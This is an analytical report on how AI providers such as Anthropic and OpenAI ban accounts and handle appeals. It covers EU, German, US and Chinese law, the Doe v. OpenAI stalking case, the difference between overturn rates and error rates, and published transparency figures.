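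Commentators disagree about how much of ChatGPT the EU's designation covers. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) cites Politico's reporting that conversations remain largely outside it. A request for the names of local election candidates should be covered, while a discussion of whom to vote for may not be. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) sees more room for supervision, because OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", which could include the chat function. In Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026), the legal scholar Tobias Mast pointed out that the Commission had published only a press release, not the decision itself.

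On either view, the designation gives a banned user no new right of appeal, because Articles 20 and 21 cover online platforms and the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. The closest it comes to a new individual entitlement is requiring OpenAI to provide a concise summary of its terms, including any existing remedies, and to publish the terms in every official language of the countries where it offers the service. A novelist who has a right to complain because of a published GPT already had that right before the designation.

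Stan argued that calling ChatGPT a platform would have given it a "safe harbour", the rule that protects companies from liability for content their users upload. This worry seems overstated because, according to the recitals of the European Union's law, the rule does not cover information that the provider itself supplies, so it would be a poor defence for an answer that ChatGPT wrote. Classifying all of ChatGPT as a platform would have been more useful to users who lose their accounts, because they would have had access to the complaint procedure and outside settlement.

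### Automated decisions and the Uber drivers

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies whether or not a chatbot is an intermediary. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if a contract with the person requires it, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

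In effect, this gives a banned user a right of internal appeal. It could also apply to a ban based on location or a failed age check, where Article 20 of the DSA probably doesn't help. The user would have to show that no person had a real part in the decision and that losing the account had serious consequences.

Dutch courts have considered both points in cases about Uber drivers. Uber closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud after its software flagged them. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that a specialist team had made the final decisions, so Article 22 did not apply. It also thought that an automatic temporary block had too little lasting effect for Article 22 to cover it. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about the closures, finding that Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement was much more than symbolic, and that drivers who lost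 their accounts lost income.

An AI provider could face the same objection if its reviewers routinely approve whatever a classifier flags. Its best defence would be evidence that reviewers read the conversation, have authority to clear the user and sometimes do so. If that defence failed, a programmer who depends on Claude for work might be in a similar position to an Uber driver, while someone who uses a free account to plan holidays probably wouldn't be. Article 22 protects only individuals, so a company that lost access would have to rely on other law.

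The EU's Court of Justice has strengthened the article since then. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on the score. A classifier's score could arguably also qualify, even if a person formally signs the ban. In February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind an automated decision. If the company claims that this would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. Such a review would suit cutoffs that rely on secret detection signals.

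### Contract terms in Germany

Germany's Federal Court of Justice went further than the DSA by requiring a hearing before a social network blocks an account. Its two rulings, in July 2021, concerned posts that Facebook had deleted as hate speech and accounts it had temporarily blocked. The court accepted that Facebook could forbid speech that German law allows, but held that its terms had to commit it to telling users about a deletion at least afterwards and about a planned block in advance. Facebook also had to commit to giving users reasons and a chance to reply, and then deciding again. Facebook's terms included none of these commitments, so the court held the relevant clauses invalid and ordered Facebook to restore the posts.

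Facebook could skip the advance hearing only in narrow exceptions defined in its terms. An AI provider could write such an exception for suspected network attacks or weapons work, and give everyone else advance notice. This would be close to the suspend-first rule, except that the provider would have to commit publicly to the exceptions.

German courts may not treat a chatbot the same way. The rulings applied the law on unfair standard terms in light of constitutional rights, and the users' freedom of expression weighed heavily because they had been speaking in public. Someone who drafts invoices with Claude has a weaker free-expression claim. The DSA also fully harmonises the rules within its scope, and member states are not supposed to keep additional requirements of their own. A provider could therefore argue that Article 17, which requires notice only by the time a block begins, has displaced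 the German requirement of a hearing. But the DSA leaves consumer protection law intact, including the EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, and a German user could rely on that.

The directive itself may help consumers elsewhere in the EU. It lists as potentially unfair a term that lets a supplier end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice when it has no serious grounds for doing so. A consumer would therefore have a good basis for challenging Anthropic's clause on ending paid subscriptions if the company used it to end a subscription overnight because of a commercial dispute. A ban for helping to build a weapon would be different, since the provider would have serious grounds.

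### Notice for business users

The EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 sets the kind of notice period that a company dependent on an AI model would want. Under Article 4, an online marketplace or similar service must send a business user its reasons at least 30 days before ending the user's access altogether. The business can clarify the facts through the service's internal complaints procedure, and the service must restore access without undue delay if it reverses its decision. The notice period does not apply if the law requires a faster termination, if national law provides an imperative reason for one, or if the service can show that the business repeatedly broke its terms.

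However, the regulation covers only services that help businesses offer goods or services directly to consumers. An app store does this, but an API that supplies a model to a coding startup doesn't connect the startup with its customers. So Windsurf probably would have had no claim to 30 days' notice, even if it had been a European company selling to European consumers. A business that sold through an app directory inside ChatGPT would have a stronger claim.

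In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing the regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law, because it thought newer laws had made most of the regulation redundant. Article 4 would stay in force until the end of 2032, since other EU laws refer to it. The notice rule remains in force unless and until a repeal agreed by Parliament and the member states takes effect. The package would also amend Article 22 of the GDPR, making it easier for companies to justify an automated decision as necessary for a contract.

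### The United States

American law has no general equivalent of these procedures for AI accounts, so a banned user usually has to start with the contract. Courts generally read a duty of good faith into contracts, but they are reluctant to let it override a clause that expressly lets one side end the agreement. A user whose terms permit termination at any time may therefore lose even if the provider misread the evidence. Even when the provider breaches the contract, a liability cap like Anthropic's leaves most individuals with little reason to sue.

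Many companies also keep disputes out of court. On its *Informal Dispute Resolutions* page, OpenAI asks users to submit a form and allows 60 days for an informal solution. After that, either side can begin arbitration, in which a private decision-maker replaces the judge. Users may opt out of mandatory arbitration. Courts usually enforce arbitration clauses under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, and in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) the US Supreme Court allowed companies to use them to rule out class actions. Thousands of users with the same complaint about a faulty classifier might then each have to bring a separate case.

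Unlike a provider's own appeals form, arbitration gives the user a decision-maker who doesn't work for the provider. But an arbitrator mainly applies the contract, so arbitration won't help an innocent user much if the contract lets the provider act on suspicion. The 60-day wait also makes the process nearly useless to someone who needs the account for work next week.

A legislature could require providers to give reasons for cutting off access and to offer appeals, but providers might challenge such a law under the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reviewed Florida and Texas laws that restricted content moderation by large social networks. The majority reasoned that a company expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts in a feed. The laws also required platforms to explain certain moderation decisions to the users affected, and the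 Court told the lower courts to examine whether this requirement unduly burdened the platforms' expression.

An AI provider could plausibly claim a similar right to decide what its model will write. Closing an account because of a foreign phone number is much less clearly a form of expression. Requiring a short factual notice after a ban would interfere less with a provider's speech than forcing it to generate text it objects to. A requirement to explain millions of bans individually would be easier to attack as too burdensome, so an exception for spam and mass-produced accounts might help such a law survive a legal challenge.

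Anti-discrimination law sets some limits on why a provider can cut off a user. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act forbids businesses from discriminating by national origin or citizenship, among other grounds, and the state's highest court has applied it to online services. A Russian citizen in San Francisco who lost an account purely because of their citizenship might have a claim. The man in New Zealand probably wouldn't, since the act protects people within California's jurisdiction.

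### China

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023, put more emphasis on making providers act. They apply to services that generate text, images and other content for the public in mainland China. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers someone using its service for illegal activity must respond in line with the law and its user agreement. It can warn the user, restrict functions, or suspend or end the service. It must also keep records and report the matter to the authorities. This reporting duty covers illegal activity in general, while Article 18 of the EU's DSA requires hosting services to alert the police only to suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety.

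The measures also give users some protection. Providers must sign service agreements that set out both sides' rights and duties, and Article 13 requires them to provide a safe, stable and continuous service. Article 15 requires them to offer an accessible channel for complaints, publish how they handle complaints and how long it will take, deal with complaints promptly and report the result. Article 20 of the DSA requires only timely handling, so the Chinese rule is more concrete about deadlines.

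But the measures do not require providers to give reasons for a cutoff, have a person review it or let an independent body settle disputes. Providers have good reason to close an account when in doubt, because leaving an offender's account open risks trouble with the authorities, while wrongly closing one mostly risks a complaint that the provider itself will decide. This is particularly true when the suspected offence is political and the definition of illegal content is broad.

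## Appeals to the provider

Wherever they live, users usually complain first to the company that closed their account. In an internal appeal, the user asks the provider to review its own decision. The appeal poses little safety risk because the account normally stays closed during the review. It is also the only realistic remedy for most banned users.

### How a user appeals

Anthropic takes appeals through a form on the Claude website, which users can reach only by logging in with the banned account. The company's Safeguards team can then investigate why the user lost access. To contest a warning, a user instead sends an email with details of their situation and account. The login requirement makes it harder for strangers to appeal in someone else's name, but if a thief has taken over the account, its owner may be unable to reach the form.

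Waiting times vary a lot. Belo had its accounts back after 15 hours, while Amy's father waited three to four weeks for a final refusal. Anthropic tells users that its replies are slower than normal because of a recent launch and a rise in email, so a banned user may wait longer for reasons unrelated to their case.

OpenAI takes appeals by email or through its support service. It "may reassess" the decision in light of any new information, and it reverses the action if the appeal succeeds. OpenAI also warns that it may act against people who misuse the complaints process, such as by sending manifestly unfounded notices. The warning could deter people from flooding the system, but it might also worry an honest user who doesn't know which rule they supposedly broke and can't tell whether their appeal will seem unfounded.

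Google's appeals process depends on what the user has lost access to. Someone whose whole Google account is disabled can sign in to start an appeal. One of the programmers who lost access only to Antigravity appealed repeatedly and got no reply. A user in that position can't tell whether Google has refused the appeal or nobody has read it.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises on its appeals page to answer by a certain date, or to give the case to someone who was not involved in the original decision. The Santa Clara Principles call for a new reviewer because people tend to defend their own judgements. A small team of biology specialists might struggle to provide one, but it could at least hide the first reviewer's conclusion from the second.

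The two companies also don't specify what the reviewer has to decide, which lawyers call the standard of review. A reviewer could ask whether the ban was reasonable on the evidence available at the time, or whether the user actually broke the rule. A user whose API key was stolen and misused would probably win an appeal only if the reviewer asked the second question. Anthropic's policy allows it to act on suspicion, so a reviewer who checked only whether the policy permitted the ban could uphold a ban on an innocent user. Reviewing the facts afresh makes more sense, particularly if nobody has yet heard the user's side.

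Users also get little guidance on what evidence to send, and a vague notice leaves them to guess.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

The overturn rate is the share of appeals that end with the provider reversing its decision. It can differ widely from the share of bans that were wrong.

If the hypothetical provider whose detector flagged 45,000 violators and 19,900 innocent users banned all of them, about 31% of its bans would be wrong. In this example, 20% of the innocent users and 10% of the violators appeal, and reviewers restore access for 90% of the innocent appellants and 5% of the guilty ones.

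| | Banned | Appeal | Restored | Still banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent users | 19,900 | 3,980 | 3,582 | 16,318 |
| Violators | 45,000 | 4,500 | 225 | 44,775 |
| Total | 64,900 | 8,480 | 3,807 | 61,093 |

On appeal, the provider reverses 3,807 of 8,480 decisions, or 45%. This rate is higher than the share of all its bans that are wrong, because it covers only the bans that users appealed. Most wrongful bans are never corrected. After all the appeals, 16,318 innocent users remain banned, about 27% of the remaining bans. The reviewers do well with the cases they see, but they don't see most of the wrongful bans because four in five innocent users don't appeal.

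People have many reasons not to appeal. Someone with a free account may find it easier to switch to another chatbot, and others may not understand the notice or assume nobody will read their appeal. But some violators have a strong incentive to appeal. For example, a reseller who runs hundreds of accounts loses almost nothing by contesting every ban.

The overturn rate therefore changes with who appeals and how carefully the reviewers work, even if the bans stay the same. In each row below, the provider has made the same 19,900 mistakes.

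| What changes | Overturn rate | Innocent users still banned | Violators restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% | 16,318 | 225 |
| 40% of violators appeal | 20% | 16,318 | 900 |
| Reviewers restore only 30% of innocent appellants | 17% | 18,706 | 225 |
| 60% of innocent users appeal | 67% | 9,154 | 225 |

The provider with the highest overturn rate treats its users best, perhaps because its notices are clear and its appeal form is easy to find. A rate of 17% or 20% could result from careless reviewers or many hopeless appeals, even though it looks more reassuring. The same competing explanations apply to Anthropic's low overturn rate in the first half of 2025.

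To estimate its real error rate, a provider would have to check bans that nobody appealed. It could pick 1,000 bans at random and have experienced reviewers examine each one from scratch. If about 310 turned out to be wrong, the true share would probably lie between 28% and 34%. The reviewers would still miss errors that only the user could reveal, such as a ban for something done with a stolen key, unless they also contacted the people in the sample.

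### Doe v. OpenAI

The invented provider also made mistakes when it let 225 violators back in, and some of those mistakes could be dangerous. A woman suing in San Francisco as Jane Doe alleges that OpenAI made such a mistake with her ex-boyfriend. Her law firm, Edelson PC, gives her account in its *Complaint* (2026), and most of it remains an allegation. Doe knows about the man's appeal because he blind-copied her on his emails with OpenAI, which her lawyers can quote. She doesn't have his chat logs, so her lawyers have to infer much of what OpenAI's reviewers saw.

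The man was a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur. According to the complaint, months of heavy ChatGPT use convinced him that he had invented a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. He also allegedly used ChatGPT to write dozens of reports that imitated psychological assessments of Doe, and sent them to her family, friends and colleagues. One report gave her a "Final Integrity Score" of 26% and him 96%.

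On about 28 August 2025, OpenAI closed a man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and he appealed immediately. OpenAI warned him that a high volume of requests might delay its answer, but it refused the appeal later that day, saying it had carefully reviewed the account and would consider no further appeals. The next day it emailed him to say it had "incorrectly deactivated" his access, apologised and restored the account. Doe alleges that a human member of the safety team made that decision. The email did not explain what had changed.

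OpenAI's decision to restore the account may be easier to defend than the complaint suggests. The complaint alleges that the reviewed account contained conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". But it takes those titles from a screenshot that the man sent Doe on about 25 September, four weeks after OpenAI restored the account, so the conversations may not have existed in August. The second title may also be less sinister than it sounds, because *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, suggests that it refers to the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women suffocates fetuses. One of his files, listed in the complaint, discussed a claim of 400 million such suffocations every night. A classifier could conceivably have mistaken material like that for plans to cause mass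 casualties.

If so, the reviewer may have been right that the man was not working on a weapon. But a reviewer who checks only the original accusation can miss a different danger in the same account. OpenAI had evidence of one within days, when the man emailed its Trust and Safety team to demand compensation and the return of his paid subscription. His email linked to a ChatGPT report that scored Doe under her full name. OpenAI treated the email as a login problem and offered help if he sent a screen recording. He replied that this was "a matter of life or death" and that he was writing 215 scientific papers too fast to read them. OpenAI then restored his full subscription, according to the complaint.

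On 13 November Doe reported the man to OpenAI as her stalker, described the reports and asked for a permanent ban. A support employee replied the next day that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that OpenAI was reviewing it. Doe alleges that she heard nothing more and that OpenAI did not restrict the account. Over the following weeks the man left her threatening voicemails and, she alleges, used ChatGPT to encode a threatening message that he sent to her and her family.

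Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent to stand trial and ordered him into a mental health facility. The state did not transfer him from jail in time, so on 8 April the court dismissed the charges and released him, according to Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026). Doe argues in her complaint that the arrest proved the original ban was necessary. The arrest suggests that he was dangerous, but a bomb threat is weak evidence that he had used ChatGPT to develop weapons the previous August.

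Doe's lawyers contacted OpenAI on the day of the release order and sued on 9 April. OpenAI suspended the account on 8 April, according to the company, or on 9 April, according to Doe's lawyers. A spokesperson said in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) that the company was reviewing the filing and had improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

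Doe's lawyers wanted more than a suspension because OpenAI had reversed one before. They asked the court to make OpenAI keep the man from using new accounts, tell Doe if he tried to regain access, warn other possible victims and the police of any threat, and hand over his chat logs. On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account closed until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the logs by 17 April, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reported.

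It is unclear whether the judge extended the order in May. *Artificial Intelligence*, Edelson PC's overview of its AI cases, describes the lawsuit but gives no outcome. Similar claims have since multiplied. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that plaintiffs' lawyers told a San Francisco judge in July that about two dozen suits over self-harm and other injuries linked to ChatGPT could soon become 50 or more. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that OpenAI faced more than 50 consumer harm suits by early September, including 30 new ones over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. If courts hold providers liable for accounts they restore but seldom for accounts they wrongly close, reviewers will have a reason to reject doubtful appeals.

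### The people an appeal leaves out

The man whose account the judge ordered closed was not a party to the case, and the court did not hear from him. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, this is a serious First Amendment problem. OpenAI may choose to close an account, but a court that orders it to do so uses government power to restrict someone's access to a means of communication. The post raises the question of whether a court could likewise cut off a person's Gmail account.

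OpenAI raised the user's free-speech rights, relying on *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that barred registered sex offenders from social networks. OpenAI argued that a ban on using ChatGPT for any purpose would likewise be too broad, because the user might simply want information. But a company defending itself against a negligence claim is a poor substitute for the user arguing his own case, because it has its own reputation to protect and may gain more from looking cautious than from getting his account restored.

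A short emergency order may still have been justified, because the alleged threats were grave and a criminal court had already found the man seriously unwell. The blog post accepts that such an order might be permissible in those circumstances. The order also had an end date, so the court could consider his interests before extending it. For the court to do that properly, someone would have had to notify him and, because he had been found incompetent, probably appoint a person to speak for him. Handing over his chat logs was harder to undo, since Doe's lawyers would still know what was in them if the court later sided with him.

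In the August appeal, by contrast, OpenAI heard the man, but Doe had no part in the process. She was not entitled to learn everything about his account, and requiring providers to consult everyone a user mentions would be unworkable and expose private conversations. But a provider can look for people at risk without contacting them. Before restoring an account flagged for violence, a reviewer could check whether the user has targeted a named person and whether anyone has reported the user. If a possible victim later reports the user, the provider should reopen the case, with the earlier flag and appeal in the same file.

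A report shouldn't lead to an automatic ban, though, because a stalker could also file one against a victim. The provider would need to compare the report with the account's activity, much as it would check a user's claim that someone had stolen their key.

Appeals over suspected violence are especially hard to judge because most of the people who appeal may well be innocent. Suppose a provider has banned 1,000 harmless users and 86 dangerous ones for apparently planning to kill someone, and all of them appeal. A reviewer who restored everyone would be right 92% of the time but would let all 86 dangerous people back in. Reviewers who mostly see false alarms may come to expect them. A provider could reduce the danger by restoring doubtful accounts with stricter filters and checking them again after a few weeks. OpenAI allegedly restored the man's account with no restrictions.

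Keeping him banned might not have protected Doe either. He could have opened another account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did, or harassed her with a different chatbot. But keeping the account closed would at least have made it harder for him to produce the reports in bulk, and OpenAI would not have told a man who trusted ChatGPT over his doctors that the company had been wrong about him.

### Appeals by publicity

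Some users believe that a popular post works better than the appeal form. Belo's case gives this some support, since it quickly regained access to Claude after its complaint spread on X. Peter Steinberger, who created the agent program OpenClaw, also briefly lost his Claude account in April 2026. He posted about it on X, the news spread quickly, and he regained access within hours. Steinberger was well known among programmers and by then worked for OpenAI, so his complaint was unusually likely to reach someone at Anthropic who could look into it.

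These cases don't prove that publicity caused the reversals. Both suspensions may have been obvious mistakes that the ordinary process would have corrected just as quickly. Successful complaints also get more attention than posts nobody shares, and people who get their accounts back through the form have little reason to write about it. Amy has campaigned publicly over her father's account, so publicity evidently doesn't always work.

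A provider's staff read social media, and a complaint with a million views probably moves up the queue. This can help the company find a serious error, and with few outside reviewers available, public criticism is one of the only ways users can apply pressure. But it favors users with large followings, such as a programmer who gets an engineer's attention when a translator in Tbilisi with 40 followers gets only the appeal form. Complaining publicly also forces people to reveal that a company has accused them of misconduct, which someone wrongly flagged for child abuse material could hardly risk.

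A provider could limit this advantage without ignoring public complaints. It could log each case that staff pick up from social media, review it by the same standard as other appeals, and compare waiting times for the two kinds of case. If a viral post exposed a faulty rule, the provider could look for everyone else the rule had affected.

### Can individual appeals fix a faulty system?

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek doubts that better individual appeals can make mass moderation accountable. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), an article about social networks, Douek criticises picturing moderation as a series of small court cases, each with a rule, a decision and an appeal. Platforms make too many decisions for that model to work. The choices that matter most come earlier, when a company designs its detection tools and decides how many errors of each kind to tolerate and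 which problems and languages to prioritise in staffing. An appeal rarely changes those choices. It corrects one result for a person who had the time and confidence to complain, and it can make the whole system look more accountable than it is.

The invented provider's appeals process restored access for 3,582 innocent users. Halving the detector's false positive rate, from 0.2% to 0.1%, would have prevented 9,950 wrongful bans, nearly three times as many, and none of those users would have had to fill in a form. Deciding every appeal correctly would have helped only another 398 people.

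Douek wants regulators to look at the system as a whole. Under one proposal, platforms would publish annual plans for moderating content and then report on whether they followed them. Another would separate the staff who enforce the rules from those responsible for growth or government relations. At an AI provider, such a separation might keep a sales team from influencing which customers lose access, a concern that the Windsurf cutoff raised.

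The criticism is a convincing argument against relying on appeals alone, but a weaker reason to neglect them. A lower error rate next year doesn't help a company that can't work today, and it gives a banned user no way to contest the provider's judgement. If uncontrolled power is objectionable in itself, as Pettit argues, each user needs some way to challenge a decision, however accurate the detector becomes. An audit of the provider's records would also miss facts that only the user can supply.

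Appeals can also improve the system if the provider treats them as evidence of wider errors. Suppose reviewers restore 30 travellers' accounts in one week and notice that all of them used the same hotel chain's internet connection. The provider could correct the rule that flagged them, search for other accounts banned for the same reason and restore those without waiting for an appeal. People who appeal are not typical of all banned users, so the provider would still need random checks to find groups who rarely complain. These corrections would help even users who never knew they could appeal, but outsiders could confirm the improvement only if the provider published how many bans it had reversed on its own initiative.

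## Transparency reports and what their numbers show

For every half-year since July 2024, Anthropic has published how many accounts it banned, how many appeals it received and how many appeals succeeded. These are the basic totals that the Santa Clara Principles ask companies to disclose. Anthropic does not separately list bans it reversed without an appeal.

### Anthropic's bans and appeals since 2024

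The last three columns of the table are calculated from Anthropic's rounded figures.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Successful appeals | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturn rate | Reversals per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4% | 1.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 3% | 1.4 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3% | 1.2 |
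| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 11% | 3.7 |

The ratios are approximate for another reason too, since an appeal in January may concern a ban from December.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months. Appeals rose by almost the same factor, but successful appeals rose about 25-fold. More than nine in ten of the successful appeals in the table date from those six months. Anthropic published these rather unflattering figures within about three weeks of the period's end.

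### What could explain the jump in 2026

The simplest explanation for the rise in bans is user growth, because more users would bring more bans even if the rules and detectors stayed the same. Outsiders would need the number of active accounts to test this. Anthropic disclosed only, in its notice for EU users, that its monthly users there were well below 45 million in the six months to October 2025, so the share of users who lose their accounts may have risen eightfold or hardly at all. Growth alone would not explain the higher overturn rate.

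Fake accounts may also have pushed up the number of bans. They can be registered with a script, and banning them doesn't cut off any genuine user. The nearly 5,000 accounts that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would make up less than 0.05% of the 2026 total, so this explanation would require far larger sweeps of fake accounts. The steady ratio of appeals to bans is weak evidence against it, because people who run disposable accounts usually have little reason to appeal, and many such bans should have lowered the ratio. But resellers may appeal in bulk, perhaps with a script.

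Anthropic may also have enforced its regional rules more strictly in 2026, which could explain the jump. It would also fit the higher overturn rate, since an honest traveller can prove where they live more easily than a novelist can prove that a violent scene was fiction. A new way of counting can't easily explain the jump, because the wording on Anthropic's pages changed one period earlier. The page for the first half of 2025 named only violations of the Usage Policy as grounds for enforcement, and the next page added the terms of service and the policy on supported regions. If Anthropic started to count location bans at that point, the later totals cover more kinds of cutoff than the earlier ones.

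The remaining explanations concern the quality of Anthropic's decisions. A more sensitive classifier could have caught more violators and more innocent people. Reviewers could have become more careful or more generous, or one faulty rule could have caused most of the errors. If a single bad rule led to 30,000 successful appeals, and reviewers granted the other appeals at the previous rate of about 3%, the total would be roughly 42,000, the number Anthropic reported.

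The published totals don't show which of these explanations is correct. The next table gives two invented breakdowns that each add up to Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026.

| | Bans | Appeals | Successful appeals | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Version A:** fake accounts | 10,000,000 | 300,000 | 3,000 | 1% |
| **Version A:** all other bans | 1,400,000 | 98,000 | 39,000 | 40% |
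| **Version B:** location | 10,000,000 | 300,000 | 39,000 | 13% |
| **Version B:** all other bans | 1,400,000 | 98,000 | 3,000 | 3% |

In version A, Anthropic has banned a huge number of fake accounts and is also banning many ordinary users by mistake. In version B, its ordinary bans are about as reliable as they used to be, and the problem is the location rule. A company deciding whether to rely on Claude would want to know which version is closer to the truth, as would a Russian citizen in Tbilisi.

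Anthropic doesn't break down its bans by reason, product or country. It also doesn't report how many bans it made without human review, how long appeals took or how many of the accounts were fake. It is unclear what Anthropic counts as a ban, so the total might include each of Belo's 60 or so accounts, which Anthropic soon restored, or none of them.

Anthropic does publish a breakdown for child safety. Of the 15,079 reports it sent to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash matching and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new images. Another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking and similar dangers. Even if every report had led to a separate ban, these cases would account for only about one ban in 750. The figures are not directly comparable with those from earlier periods, when Anthropic counted pieces of content rather than reports.

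### What OpenAI counts

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page has headline figures on government requests for data and on child safety, but none on closed accounts or appeals. In the first half of 2026 OpenAI received 794 government requests and sent 126,597 reports to NCMEC.

OpenAI reports the outcomes of government requests as well as their number. In the second half of 2025, it received 224 requests for information such as names and payment records. It disclosed data in response to 146 of them, which affected 307 accounts. A worldwide table of bans could likewise list the number of appeals, appeals granted and accounts restored.

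OpenAI publishes more about how it moderates users in the EU, where the DSA requires such reports. Its data files for 2025 sort its actions by type of violation, method of detection and kind of restriction. The cover letter explains several conventions that could mislead someone who reads only the files.

OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions of service, which is the most important caveat to its figures. If it warned 9,000 users and suspended 1,000, its figures would show 10,000 suspensions, although nine in ten of those users could still log in. The number of terminations is a better guide to how many people lost their accounts. OpenAI also counts each action separately, so when it removes a fraudulent GPT and closes its maker's account, one violation produces two entries.

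OpenAI calculates the waiting time for a broad category of violation as the median of its subcategories' median times, without weighting them by the number of reports. If it handled 10,000 reports of one kind in a typical time of one hour and ten reports of another kind in 99 hours, the figure for the whole category would be 50 hours, even though almost everyone got an answer much sooner.

Some closures may not appear in the EU figures. OpenAI's report for 2024 covered ChatGPT accounts closed for "content-related violations of law or policy", which would presumably exclude closures for a failed age check or an unsupported location. Anthropic's EU report, which runs from May to December 2025, likewise covers only part of Claude.ai. Readers cannot subtract its figures from Anthropic's worldwide total to see how Europeans fared, because the two cover different months and different parts of the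 service.

Anthropic also said that the EU's template doesn't always suit a service like Claude.ai. That is a fair complaint, but both companies have had to sort at least some of their enforcement decisions by reason to fill in the template. This weakens any argument that sorting the rest would be impractical.

### What other providers disclose

Information about bans from other companies' AI models is harder to find. Google's *EU DSA Report* for the first half of 2025 divides government orders for user data among Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, plus a category for orders that involve several services. It has no separate column for Gemini, Google's AI model. Google, Meta and Microsoft publish very detailed moderation figures for their social networks, but figures for YouTube, Facebook or LinkedIn don't show how often Google wrongly disables a programmer's coding tool.

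Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) assessed disclosure by 13 developers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. A few leading organisations had made moderate progress in reporting incidents and policy violations, and the rest had made limited progress. Developers report child sexual abuse material, but the public doesn't know how common other kinds of misuse are and so can't estimate how many flags are wrong.

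xAI, which makes Grok, was not among the 13. It did appear in a second review by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores developers on 100 points of disclosure. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, although the researchers had also made some of the criteria stricter. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14, which tied it with Midjourney for last place. Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI 14. Microsoft declined to take part. Only 7 of the 23 companies that the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 14 of 19 the year before.

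Two of the 100 points concern enforcement of the usage policy. A developer can earn one by disclosing how it enforces the policy and the other by publishing enforcement statistics. Wan and colleagues gave OpenAI only two points that they did not also give Anthropic, and neither concerned enforcement.

The index is less useful for assessing due process than it used to be. Earlier editions gave points for justifying enforcement decisions to users and for allowing appeals. Wan and colleagues replaced these with the point on statistics and another on how policies vary between regions. A developer could now get full marks on enforcement without giving banned users a reason or a way to appeal. The scores also predate Anthropic's 2026 figures.

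### Why social media companies reverse more decisions

Social media companies reverse a much larger share of contested decisions than Anthropic, which reversed 11%. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that online platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally in the DSA's first two years. This difference doesn't show whether Anthropic makes fewer mistakes or its reviewers are slower to admit them, and the users who choose to appeal may also differ.

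The Commission's figure combines decisions about individual posts with decisions about accounts, but account decisions may be reversed less often. It is often hard to tell whether a photograph breaks a nudity rule, and a platform risks little by restoring it. A company that closes an account may be acting on a series of violations. In its *Transparency Report* (2026), the independent body Appeals Centre Europe says it overturned 52% of the content removals it was able to examine, but only 35% of the account suspensions. The second figure rests on fewer than 150 cases, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

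Reversal rates also vary widely between companies that fill in the same form. Maynard calculated in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* that very large services fully or partly reversed 39% of the 45.3 million internal complaints with a reported outcome in the second half of 2025. The fashion retailer SHEIN reversed 93.5%, TikTok 46.2% and YouTube 9.6%. The rates at online shops are probably high because sellers had their product listings restored after a second review. YouTube suspended users about 1.5 million times for filing manifestly unfounded complaints, and a large number of such complaints may partly explain its low rate. Google Search received 17.8 million complaints and disclosed no outcomes.

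Even the treatment of duplicates can change the approval rate. Automattic, which owns the blogging service Tumblr, reported 3,488 approved appeals, 3,935 rejected appeals and 865 duplicates. It approved 42% of all appeals, or 47% excluding duplicates. Anthropic doesn't explain whether each of its 398,000 appeals came from a different user. If half were repeats, about 21% of the people who appealed would have got their accounts back.

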